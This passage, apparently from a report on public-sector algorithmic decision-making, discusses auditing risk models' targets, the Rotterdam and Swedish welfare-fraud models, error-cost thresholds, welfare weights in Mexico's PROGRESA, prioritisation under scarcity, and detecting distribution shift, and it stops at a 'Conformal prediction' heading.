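Coston's other case uses data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The test did not reject the null hypothesis for either impermissible proxy, so both results are inconclusive. The age result was far from the threshold, but the race result narrowly missed it, with a p-value (the chance of so strong a result if the null hypothesis were true) of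 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Because defendants under 25 are a minority in the data, the caution about common and rare outcomes also applies to the age result. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Coston stresses that even a clear pass would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime.

The rent-aid example shows that passing this test can mean little. Suppose a caseworker suspects that the model just picks out households with a lease. The city names homelessness as the permissible proxy and having a lease as the impermissible one. After recalibration, a high score means a 29% chance of homelessness and an 86% chance of a lease, and a low score means 6% and 56%. The model passes easily, with an average squared error of 0.076 for homelessness and 0.229 for leases. Much of that gap arises because homelessness is rarer. But compared with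 predicting the average rate for every household, the score also reduces the error more for homelessness (8%) than for leases (4%), so the caseworker's suspicion was wrong. The model passes even though it leaves out about 61 of the 90 households that would become homeless, because the test rules out only the wrong target that the city named.

### Retraining on another target

If the agency has the training file, its developers can keep the same features and method, substitute another reasonable target, and count how many of the top 100 change. In the rent-aid example, switching from a model that perfectly predicts filings to one that perfectly predicts homelessness would replace about 70 of the 100 households. Officials can understand that number without reading a technical report.

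Some households would change places anyway. Developers can usually fit many models to one target that are almost equally accurate but rank people a little differently, so the count needs a baseline. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide one, using the artificial copy of the care-management data. For each single target, they considered every linear model whose error was within a small margin of the best, and worked out which patients at least one of those models would move across the cut-off. For several targets together, they used a weighted average:

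score = a × predicted total cost + b × predicted avoidable cost + c × predicted chronic conditions

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and the researchers searched all possible combinations. Changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients. The single-target measure levelled off slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. Most patients were never near the cut-off, so the 5% represents a larger share of those whose decisions could realistically change.

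The researchers call people "stable points" if their result is the same under every weighting. When the programme had room for the top 10% of patients, more than half the places went to the same people whatever the weights. An agency can defend those decisions without settling which target is best, and spend its time on the cases where the result depends on the target.

Two targets can select nearly the same people and both be poor, because they can miss the same cases. If the city compared eviction filings with eviction orders, the two lists might hardly differ, since a family that leaves before the landlord goes to court appears in neither record. A large difference between the lists shows that the choice of target matters, but not which target is right. Developers who can vary the weights in a target can also choose them to produce a particular result. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched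 for the weighting that selected the most Black patients, which was 5% total cost and 95% chronic conditions. The same search could help an agency reduce a disparity or help a vendor get through an audit.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe a weighted combination that Allegheny County already uses to prioritise homeless people for housing. It adds up the predicted chances of a mental-health hospital stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Officials there could ask how many people would move on or off the list if the chance of a jail booking counted for half as much.

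### Rotterdam opens its files

Few agencies give outsiders enough access to run such tests. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of European cities how their welfare-fraud models worked, and only Rotterdam handed over its model and code. The city refused to release the training data but later disclosed it by accident in the source code of a web file containing charts.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Its target was the result of past investigations, recorded as "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

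To find out which characteristics affected the model's scores, the reporters made copies of the data and changed one thing at a time. They made everybody a man in one copy and a woman in another, with all else the same. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold. When the reporters changed all the entries about Dutch skills together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the threshold as people with good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. But those higher scores were based on very little data, because the training file contained just 52 people under 27, when a representative file of that size would have had about 880.

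These experiments show what changes the score, but not whether the change is justified, since one group may really break the rules more often. To find out, the reporters needed to know which people in the file were labeled "yes fraud". The city withheld that column on privacy grounds, so they couldn't run an equal-score comparison. According to the city's own performance reports, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random.

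Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said its own tests had found similar bias and it had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The model's code contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular age, gender or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script.

### Sweden keeps its results secret

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency uses a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming an allowance for staying home with a sick child. For three years, the agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports the code, the inputs or the results of its own fairness checks. The reporters eventually got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had criticised the model in 2018. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and included the result of each. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases,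 and the other 1,047 were chosen at random.

The random cases show how often people in each group make mistakes, whether or not the model flags them. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, it was 2.4 times as likely to select those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish one. Yet among the people the model selected, investigators found mistakes 1.2 times as often in those with a foreign background. A critic can therefore correctly cite these records to show the burden on people who did nothing wrong, while the agency can correctly cite them to show how often its suspicions were right.

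The agency justified its secrecy by saying that disclosure would help fraudsters game the system. That is a serious argument for hiding the inputs, since a parent who knew them might change what goes on the form, but a much weaker one for hiding fairness results. The reporters replied that people can't change characteristics such as where they were born, and that the supervisor had already published similar results. The agency did not explain how the figures would help anyone avoid an investigation. It also argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But the investigation itself can delay money that a family needs for rent.

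To estimate how much parents cheat, the agency checked a random sample of claims and counted any claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. The agency would not say why it chose two days, again on the grounds that the answer might help fraudsters.

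Lighthouse Reports also obtained the agency's procedure for checking fairness, applied it to the 2017 data, and found that the model would have passed. A group fails the first stage only if its share of the selected people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. By the reporters' calculation, a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. They had no later data, so the current model may behave differently.

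### Outcomes nobody sees

All these tests work only if somebody has recorded an outcome close to the one that matters, and often nobody has. The rent-aid city's phone survey would tend to miss the households it is meant to find, because people who lose their homes are hard to reach. If staff reached only half of the 50 low-score families who became homeless but reached everybody else, the homelessness rate among households without a lease would appear to be 7% instead of 13%.

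Selective labels cause a different problem, because the agency's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Suppose 20% of young welfare recipients and 20% of older ones have broken a rule. The agency investigates 100 older people at random and finds 20 violations. It investigates young people only after a tip-off, and 50 of 100 tips turn out to be right. A model trained on these 200 files will rate young people as higher risk, and testing it on more files of the same kind won't reveal the error. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related effect in models that diagnose heart trouble from electrical recordings: an outcome that the recordings barely predict can look predictable among the patients whose outcomes doctors observed. Rotterdam's training file mixed random checks with tip-offs and themed investigations. About half the people in it had a violation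 on record, compared with about 21% of those the city checked at random.

An agency that inspects people can investigate some of them at random, as Rotterdam and Sweden both did, and set those cases aside to test the model. This is harder for agencies that detain people. The COMPAS data, for example, cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend, and no judge will release dangerous people at random to supply the missing cases.

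The rent-aid city can test its model better than most because it draws lots among the households with the top score, which leaves 40 of them without grants by chance. About 11 of those 40 become homeless, which is enough to show that most top-scoring households would have kept their homes without a grant. If the scores were finer and had no ties, the city would pay the 100 highest-scoring households. If few of them then became homeless, officials could credit the grants, but they would have no similar households without grants for comparison.

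## Who decides which errors and which people count most?

Suppose the developer in the rent-aid example corrects the model's target by replacing eviction filings with each household's risk of becoming homeless without a grant, and the new estimates are right on average at every level of risk. The city still has to decide how much risk justifies a $2,000 grant, and whether a loss to one household matters more than the same loss to another. More data on homelessness can't settle either question, but it is possible to calculate the answers implied by a policy already in use.

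### The cost of each error

If the city pays a household that would have kept its home anyway, it makes a false positive error, which costs C_FP. If it refuses a household that then becomes homeless, it makes a false negative error (a missed case), which costs C_FN. Let p be the household's risk without a grant. The expected cost of paying is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of refusing is p × C_FN. The city should therefore pay when

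(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. A needless grant wastes $2,000. Suppose officials value the harm of one household's homelessness at $20,000. A missed case then costs $18,000, because the city saves the $2,000 grant, and the threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 18,000) = 0.10. If an official put the harm at $40,000 instead, a missed case would cost $38,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.05, with the same model and data.

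The table shows what the two thresholds would mean for the 1,000 applicants, assuming for now that a grant always prevents homelessness.

| Risk score | Households | Would become homeless without a grant | Cost of paying them all | Cost per case of homelessness prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 100 | 35 | $200,000 | $5,700 |
| 10% to 25% | 100 | 20 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 200 | 15 | $400,000 | $26,700 |
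| Under 5% | 600 | 20 | $1,200,000 | $60,000 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the city pays 200 households and prevents 55 of the 90 cases. With a threshold of 0.05, it pays 400 households and prevents 70. The extra 200 grants cost about $26,700 for each additional case prevented, which is worth paying if a case of homelessness does $40,000 of harm but not if it does $20,000. A threshold of 0.5 would produce the fewest total errors, but choosing it for that reason would mean treating a wasted grant and a missed case as equally bad.

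Officials can also work backwards from a threshold t that somebody else chose:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t

The city can afford only 100 grants, and the last household to get one has a risk of 25%. At that cut-off, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so a missed case counts as much as three wasted grants, or $6,000. If officials chose to stop there, they value a missed case at a third of the $18,000 they would have named when asked. If they stopped because the money ran out, the cut-off shows only that they value it at $6,000 or more. They can then tell the city council that another $200,000 would prevent 20 more cases at $10,000 each, and let the council decide whether it has a better use for the money.

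The same calculation works for courts. In the pretrial validation study described earlier, about 30% of defendants with the highest score failed to appear. A judge who detained all of them for that reason would be treating one missed hearing as at least 2.3 times as bad as jailing somebody who would have turned up (0.7 / 0.3). A false positive harms the person in jail, who usually has no say in the threshold.

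Officials need a probability to work backwards from a cutoff to the trade-off between errors that it implies. A hospital that offers a programme to everyone above the 97th percentile of a risk score can't calculate that trade-off until it knows how often patients with a score at that percentile have the outcome.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a threshold can also vary from case to case. Officials are weighing people as well as errors if they put the harm of homelessness at $40,000 for a family with small children and $20,000 for a single adult. The family then qualifies at a risk of 5% and the adult at 10%.

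### Risk and benefit

The threshold rule assumed that every grant works. Without that assumption, the city needs the treatment effect (here, the fall in risk), and a grant is worth paying when

treatment effect × harm of homelessness > cost of the grant

If the harm is valued at $20,000, a grant is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points. For the heavily indebted household described earlier, whose risk falls from 60% to 55%, the benefit is $1,000 (0.05 × $20,000), which is less than the grant costs. For the household whose risk falls from 30% to 5%, the benefit is $5,000. Both households would get a grant under a risk threshold of 0.10.

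To estimate treatment effects, an agency needs records of similar people with and without the service, preferably from an experiment that assigned it at random. Few agencies have such records. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that agencies and firms can sometimes make good decisions without them, because they only need to know which side of a threshold each case falls on. If a firm sends an offer whenever it would raise a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, a model that estimates an effect of 9 points when the true effect is 3 still leads to the right decision. An estimate of 0.5 when the true effect is 1.1 is much closer but leads to the wrong decision.

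They tested this on data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown an advert to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated how much the advert raised each user's chance of converting (taking the action the advertiser wanted). The other, an ordinary decision tree, learned only from the 15% who had not seen the advert and predicted which users would convert without it. The researchers then used each model to choose whom to target among users kept out of training. The ordinary model did at least as well however many users they targeted, although the other had learned from more than six times as much data. Users who were likely to convert anyway also tended to respond most to the advert, and conversions are much easier to predict than the small differences an advert makes.

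Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that predicted outcomes can stand in for effects when the two are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the agency needs only a ranking. A strong correlation can make up for a small advantage in estimation, and vice versa. The approach has done badly in campaigns to keep customers from leaving, where contacting some customers makes them more likely to leave.

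Rent aid meets the last two conditions fairly well, and the first only in part. A grant can't lower a household's risk below zero, so a household with a 4% risk can gain at most 4 percentage points. If officials require a gain of 10 points, they can safely refuse the 800 households with scores under 10% without knowing the treatment effects. Among the other 200, the risk score may be a poor guide, because the households with the highest risk may also have the largest debts. The city could focus on those 200, for example by giving grants to some of them at random and following up with all of them. An experiment like that is needed to find out whether risk is a good stand-in for the effect of a grant, and Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves say that estimates of effects remain important for evaluating decisions.

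### Welfare weights in a Mexican cash-transfer programme

An agency may favour one group because it expects that group to gain more, or because it cares more about that group. A welfare weight measures the second reason, as the value a policy places on a gain to one person relative to the same gain to another. Agencies rarely publish their welfare weights, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a way to infer them from how a programme ranks people.

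Suppose the city ranks two households equally for a grant. The grant would lower the risk of homelessness by 20 points for the household without a lease and by 15 points for the one with a lease. If the city cares only about preventing homelessness, the equal ranking makes sense only if the city gives a gain to the household without a lease three quarters (15/20) of the weight it gives the same gain to the other. Someone who saw only the ranking would conclude that the city treats the two alike.

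With thousands of households and several outcomes, the method has four steps.

1. Analysts take data from an experiment and estimate how much the programme changes each outcome for each kind of household. Björkegren and colleagues use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups of households with different treatment effects.
2. They take the order of priority that the programme actually gave to households.
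3. They write down a formula for the value of helping a household: welfare weight × (gain in the main outcome + value of the gains in other outcomes + a constant for help that has no measured effect). The welfare weight depends on characteristics such as income and family size.
4. A computer searches for the weights and values that make the real order most probable, allowing for some random error in the ranking. The analysts repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how uncertain the answers are.

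The researchers applied their method to PROGRESA, a program the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they kept up doctor's visits or school attendance. A poverty score based on features such as income, housing materials and language determined who had priority. The government randomly chose which of 506 villages would start in 1998 and which in 2000, so researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. The analysis covered 6,642 households with children and three outcomes: consumption per person, young children's sick days, and school days that older children missed.

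Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than other households of similar income and size whose heads were similar in age and education. But the payments raised indigenous households' consumption by much more. After Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this, the ranking was consistent with an 11.7% lower weight on indigenous households. A government that valued outcomes the same way but weighted all households equally would have ranked indigenous households much further ahead.

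The ranking also implied a weight 0.14% lower for each 1% of extra income and 5.7% higher for each additional household member. It implied a weight 32.8% lower for households whose head had finished high school, but this estimate is much less certain. Only about 0.5% of household heads had finished high school, and the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference.

The method revealed little about how the programme valued health and schooling. The best estimate put the value of a day of school at 3% of a person's daily consumption, but any value up to 36% was compatible with the data. The best estimate for preventing a child's sick day was negative, which is hard to believe as a government's view. When the researchers surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021, respondents valued a day of school and a prevented sick day at about a third of a day's consumption each.

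Björkegren and colleagues also calculated which households would have had priority under other values. If the government had cared only about schooling, it would have favoured richer households, and children would have missed an average of 0.140 school days a month instead of 0.168. If it had cared only about health, it would have cut sick days per young child from 0.637 to 0.567 and put somewhat more emphasis on indigenous households. A ministry could show those figures to a parliamentary committee, whose members could debate schooling and health without having to understand the score.

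The inference depends on several assumptions. Analysts choose which outcomes to include, and the method treats any others as having no value to the government. They also choose which characteristics can affect the weight a person receives. If officials favoured one ethnic group and the analysts left ethnicity out, the bias might look like a preference for a certain income level. The experiment must include the kinds of people the programme would normally turn away, because otherwise nobody knows what they would have gained. The gains must also differ between households, or analysts cannot tell whether officials chose people because they cared more about them or because they expected them to benefit more.

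The analysts also have to choose a scale for each outcome. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in logarithms, so a 10% rise counts the same for a poor household as for a richer one. An extra peso therefore counts for more in a poor household, and the extra weight on low incomes adds to this effect.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the 11.7% does not show what officials intended. The government set its priorities before it had the experiment's results, using a score meant to identify poverty. Officials may not have known that indigenous households would gain more. Björkegren and colleagues describe the weights as those "consistent with" the policy, and suggest that officials who dislike the result could change the ranking. Such a figure seems best used as a reason to ask officials whether they accept the trade-off.

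### Goals and limits

Officials who want to give some people more weight can build that weight into the objective, or they can instead add a constraint, a rule that every acceptable solution must satisfy. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains that this choice affects the result because a solution gets no credit for doing better than a constraint requires. A developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new building, and otherwise wants to maximise profit, will usually build exactly that number. A city could hire private bus companies that maximise profit as long as they provide some service to poor districts, or it could run a public service that provides as much access as its budget allows. Both arrangements take access and cost into account, but they can produce very different bus routes.

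In the rent-aid example, the council might want families with children to count for more. It could give them a weight of 1.5, so that lowering a family's risk by 12 points counts as much as lowering a single adult's by 18. Or it could require that at least 40 of the 100 grants go to families. In a month when 45 families would get grants anyway, the quota has no effect, and a family's gain counts the same as anyone else's. In a month when only 30 would, the city has to give families ten grants that would have gone to other households. If the last family added gains 8 points and the refused household with the most to gain would have gained 16, the quota in effect gives that family a weight of 2, which the council did not choose and which will change from month to month.

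A quota has advantages too. Anyone can check whether the city met it, and nobody has to say in public that one person's home counts 1.5 times as much as another's. But officials who adopt a quota should occasionally ask for the weight it implies.

Some values appear in neither the objective nor the constraints, which is again the problem of omitted payoffs. Laufer and colleagues write that nobody can tell from the mathematics alone whether an omission was careless or deliberate. A shirt company that chooses its supplier by price may not know that the cheapest factory is dangerous, or may know and prefer not to say. The formula is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs meeting minutes, emails or interviews to tell them apart.

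### More places or a better model

Laufer and colleagues also warn against splitting linked decisions into separate problems and treating the answer to one as fixed in the other. In the rent-aid example, the developer takes the 100 grants as given and tries to choose the best 100 households, but the city could spend the developer's fee on more grants instead.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies this choice for programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need, such as Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on a cash transfer in Kenya which suggests that the people who gain most are not always the poorest. An agency that puts the worst-off first may therefore have to accept a smaller total benefit.

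In their model, the worst-off make up a share β of the population, and the agency can screen a share α, meaning that it can look closely at that many people to see who needs help. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it screens. The agency can raise this value by increasing α or by improving its predictions. The researchers measure the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. They then compare the two options:

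prediction-access ratio = gain from more screening / gain from better prediction

If the ratio is 2, the agency would find twice as many additional people among the worst-off by adding a point of screening capacity as by adding a point of R². It should then expand screening unless a point of capacity costs more than twice as much as a point of R².

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, if outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, small improvements in prediction are most valuable when the predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. In between, expanding capacity usually helps more. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and a programme can screen no more people than there are in the worst-off group, a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as a small improvement in prediction. If capacity is very small compared with need, it can help vastly more.

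They then tested the result on German employment records, which don't follow bell curves. The data cover 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. A model trained on the first two years predicted the length of the periods that began in 2015. Its R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of periods lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany.

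Out of 1,000 newly unemployed people, about 150 would still be out of work after a year. If an employment office could screen 100 people, it would find 15 of the 150 by picking names at random and 42 by using the model. If it could screen 250, it would find 84 with the model. To find three quarters of the 150, it would need to screen about 400 people, whereas with a perfect model it could find all of them by screening 150. When the researchers simulated raising either screening capacity or accuracy by 10 percentage points, extra screening found more people over a wide range of programme sizes. Extra accuracy found more only when they replaced the model with random selection and the office could already screen at least 10% of jobseekers.

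A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions, did nearly as well, reducing the policy's value by 1% to 8%. The tree fits on a sheet of paper, so a caseworker can read it and dispute its rules. An office could make up the lost value by screening somewhat more people, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show how to work out how many more.

These results depend on the definition of value. Screening someone who turns out to be fine counts as harmless, which is reasonable for a job centre interview but would be indefensible for a fraud investigation. Someone who is out of work for 366 days counts fully, while someone who finds a job after 364 days doesn't count at all. Identifying a person counts as success even if the office has nothing useful to offer them. A point of capacity and a point of R² can be compared only once somebody puts a price on each. When the researchers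 set the price of capacity at four times that of accuracy, prediction became the better investment in more situations, though expanding very small programmes was still worthwhile.

A city could also spend less on identifying individuals and help whole neighbourhoods instead. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that this works better when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.

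### Ranking under scarcity

However good the scores are, a strict ranking treats people just above and just below the cut-off very differently. In the rent-aid example, a household with a risk of 25.0% gets $2,000 and one with 24.9% gets nothing. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how this affects groups not named in the ranking.

The researchers compared two simple rules. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before it moves on to the next. If the money runs out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance of being served. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget. They applied both to October 2024 figures on people in a large North American city's shelters. Strict ranking put families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. The weighted rule gave 70% of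 places to families and 30% to single adults, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily.

Neither rule uses refugee status, but refugees in that city were more likely than others to be in families. If the city could house 5% of the shelter population, which Moon and Guha consider realistic, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else would get housing under strict ranking. An official might think little of a gap of about one percentage point, but someone waiting for a home might notice that refugees would have a 26% better chance. Under weighted shares, the relative gap would fall to 13%.

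The absolute and relative gaps can also move differently as the budget changes. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another get help. If a small increase in funds raises both figures by one percentage point, the absolute gap stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. The relative gap is most unstable when one group gets almost no help, which often happens under strict ranking when money is short.

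Whether the refugees' advantage is unfair depends on whether families should come first. If they should, the gap is a side effect of a justified priority, and the weighted rule reduces it by giving some families' places to single adults. If the city put families first mainly because it had always done so, the gap is a reason to reconsider that priority. Moon and Guha object to officials who treat efficient targeting as a substitute for money. In the shelter example, everyone's chances get worse as housing becomes scarcer, whichever rule the city uses. Moon and Guha do not argue against setting priorities, and they accept that a lottery may be hard to defend when some people's needs are much more urgent.

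### The case against optimising predictions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a more sweeping criticism. It uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then use the predictions to make decisions about them. The definition includes pretrial risk scores, but not maps of where crime is likely or software that applies a benefit rule written by officials. The researchers found 47 examples in 387 articles and reports and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse.

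"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, proxies may miss the goal, and the cases at hand may differ from the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Epic, a large health-software company, said that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Adjusting a model so that it performs equally well for different groups can leave old inequalities in place. People need a way to challenge decisions, and a serious appeals process costs money that the system was supposed to save. Finally, people may change their behaviour in response to a score. A proposed scheme for allocating kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

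An invented example in the paper shows how the objections combine. A state replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts each applicant's chance of an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But where applicants live strongly predicts accidents, so the rule favours wealthy districts and some families move house to get a licence. Parents can't plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify, and a teenager who fails gets no explanation to challenge on appeal. An age limit of 16 predicts accidents much less accurately, but everyone can understand it and legislators can debate it.

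Wang and colleagues value that debate and argue that predictive optimisation removes it. Officials who write a rule by hand may have to discuss several goals and settle conflicts between them. Officials who adopt a model can say that the rule is whatever predicts the outcome best, which makes a political choice look technical. The researchers therefore want developers and agencies to prove that a tool is not harmful before they use it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is. The abstract of their 2023 draft called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the version published in 2024 says instead that the problems cause the approach to fail on its own terms.

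Defenders reply that the alternatives are often worse and less open. Wang and colleagues report Johnson and Zhang's argument that officials typically start designing a welfare rule from a vague agreement to help "deserving" people. The officials then pick characteristics that seem relevant, such as income or number of children, divide each into categories, and combine the categories into eligibility conditions. Nobody defines the goal precisely or tests whether the rule achieves it, and an interest group can get its own category added. Human judgement is vaguer still, since a judge who decides by experience need not state any goals. Both methods give some errors and people more weight than others, usually without anyone writing the weights down.

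Wang and colleagues accept much of this account but doubt that the faults are inevitable. Officials can test a handwritten rule, even if they seldom do, and simple formulas that a clerk can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also reject the claim that many public decisions need only a prediction, as the decision to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. In their research, they found no case where officials could identify the best action without estimating effects. Their position is stronger than the Criteo result supports, at least for advertising, where predicted outcomes were good enough, although it took a randomised experiment to show this.

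The objections matter more in some programmes than in others. If the rent-aid city pays a household that didn't need the money, it wastes $2,000 and harms nobody directly, so a mediocre model that does better than the waiting list may be worth using while the city collects better evidence. If a court detains somebody needlessly, that person may lose a job or a home, so it is reasonable to demand much stronger proof before using a model.

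The defenders are right that an explicit model is easier to question than a judge's intuition, but only if the agency publishes the threshold and somebody calculates what it implies. The weights in older methods can stay hidden for a long time. PROGRESA's original score was a fairly simple formula, and village meetings reviewed the resulting lists, yet Björkegren and colleagues were still working out more than twenty years later how much weight it gave to indigenous families.

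## How can officials tell that a model no longer fits the cases in front of them?

Even if a city chooses a sound target and a defensible threshold, its model can go wrong because applicants, landlords or the law have changed since the developer collected the training data. Staff can see some of these changes in the application forms as soon as the forms arrive. Others appear only after months of outcomes, or when someone who knows the local courts mentions a new rule.

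### What can change

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) classifies distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. X stands for the features and Y for the outcome.

| What changes | Name | Policy example | When staff can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases, P(X) | Covariate shift | An employment office uses a model from another region, where jobseekers were younger | As soon as people apply |
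| The rate of the outcome, P(Y) | Label shift | A recession doubles the share of jobseekers who stay out of work for a year | When the outcomes come in |
| The link between features and outcome, P(Y given X) | Concept shift | Employers stop asking for a certificate that used to help people find work | When staff compare outcomes with scores |

Almost every real shift mixes all three. Suppose that households without a lease rise from 40% to 60% of applicants in the rent-aid example, while the risks within each group stay the same. This change in the mix of cases also changes the outcome rates. Filings fall from 140 to 110, because households with a lease face a filing four times as often (20% against 5%). Homelessness rises from 90 households to about 106, because the households that leave without a filing are the ones without a lease. An official who watched only filings, the target variable,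 would think that need had gone down.

### When acting on a score changes the data

A model can itself cause a shift because people act on its predictions, which researchers call performative prediction. With the risk scores used earlier to work out thresholds, 35 of the 100 highest-risk households would become homeless without a grant, compared with 20 of the next 100. The city gives grants to the top 100, which keeps 25 of those 35 households in their homes. That year's records then show 10 cases of homelessness in the top 100 and 20 in the next 100. If the developer retrains the model on those records without noting who got a grant, the model will rank the lower-risk kind of household above the higher-risk kind. The city will give grants to the lower-risk households next year, and retraining the same way on that year's records will reverse the ranking again.

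Predictions can also make themselves come true. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where police send more officers to districts with higher forecast crime, and more officers make more arrests. Imagine two districts with equal crime. One had 60% of last year's arrests, so it gets 60% of the patrols. If arrests are proportional to patrols, it will have 60% of the arrests again this year. The forecast is accurate every year, so retraining doesn't change it.

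Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that fraud detection models need constant updating because people adapt to them. Regular retraining is the usual remedy for an outdated model, but the researchers urge caution when the model's output strongly influences the data collected next. At a minimum, the agency has to record who received help.

### Testing on another year or another place

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. Those cases come from the same years and offices as the rest, so a good result is little evidence of how the model will perform next year or in another county. In a stricter test, developers train the model on, say, 2021 to 2023 and test it on 2024, or train it on every district but one and test it on the district left out. The agency can then see how much accuracy the model loses in a new year or district. But this test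 covers only changes that already appear in the data.

### The population stability index

The population stability index needs no outcomes at all, which makes it a popular check in the months before outcomes arrive. Staff divide cases into categories, such as lease and no lease, and compare each category's share of the new cases with its share of the old ones:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

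For households without a lease, the share rises from 0.40 to 0.60, which contributes 0.20 × ln(1.5) = 0.081. For households with a lease, it falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which contributes −0.20 × ln(0.667) = 0.081. The index is the sum of the two, 0.16. By the usual rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change that somebody should look into, and a higher value means a major change.

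The result depends on what staff compare. Many organisations track only the scores. With the model that predicts filings perfectly, the share of applicants with a high score falls from 14% to 11%, and the index for the scores is 0.008, so the city would get no warning unless it also tracked leases.

The cut-offs also don't adjust for sample size. If a small office divides 100 old cases and 100 new ones into ten bands, chance alone will produce an index of about 0.18 on average. In a large agency, an index far below the cut-offs can still reflect a real change that matters a great deal for a small group.

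Suppose the same kinds of household apply as before, but a court moratorium stops landlords from filing for eviction. Some tenants stay because nobody can remove them. Others leave under pressure from the landlord, and 80 of the 1,000 households still become homeless. The features and the model's scores have not changed, so the index is zero for both.

Checking the scores against the target would reveal the moratorium but could easily mislead the city about what to do. All 140 high scores would look like false alarms. If a developer responded by retraining the model on the moratorium year, it would give every household a risk of zero and match the court's records perfectly. The city would have to track homelessness itself to learn that people are still losing their homes. Any court employee could have told the city about the moratorium on the first day.

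### Scores for unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a single case lies from the training data, whereas the index describes a whole group of applicants. In one simple version, the developer puts all features on a common scale, finds the ten training cases most similar to the new one, and calculates the average distance to them. The developer does the same for each training case to find out what distances are normal. If the new case is farther from its neighbours than 99% of the training cases are from theirs, the system flags it for a closer look.

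Such a score can pick up unusual combinations that no single feature reveals. A rent of $700 and a monthly income of $6,000 might each be common in the training file, but hardly any household has both. The caseworker who gets the flag knows that the model's past accuracy is poor evidence about this household.

The model may predict correctly for an unfamiliar case and wrongly for a familiar one. During the moratorium, every applicant would look familiar. By design, this version also flags about 1% of ordinary cases. Distance becomes harder to interpret as the number of features grows, because irrelevant differences add up. Allegheny County's rent-assistance data has roughly 7,000 features, so somebody would first have to decide which ones should count when measuring similarity.

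### Conformal prediction

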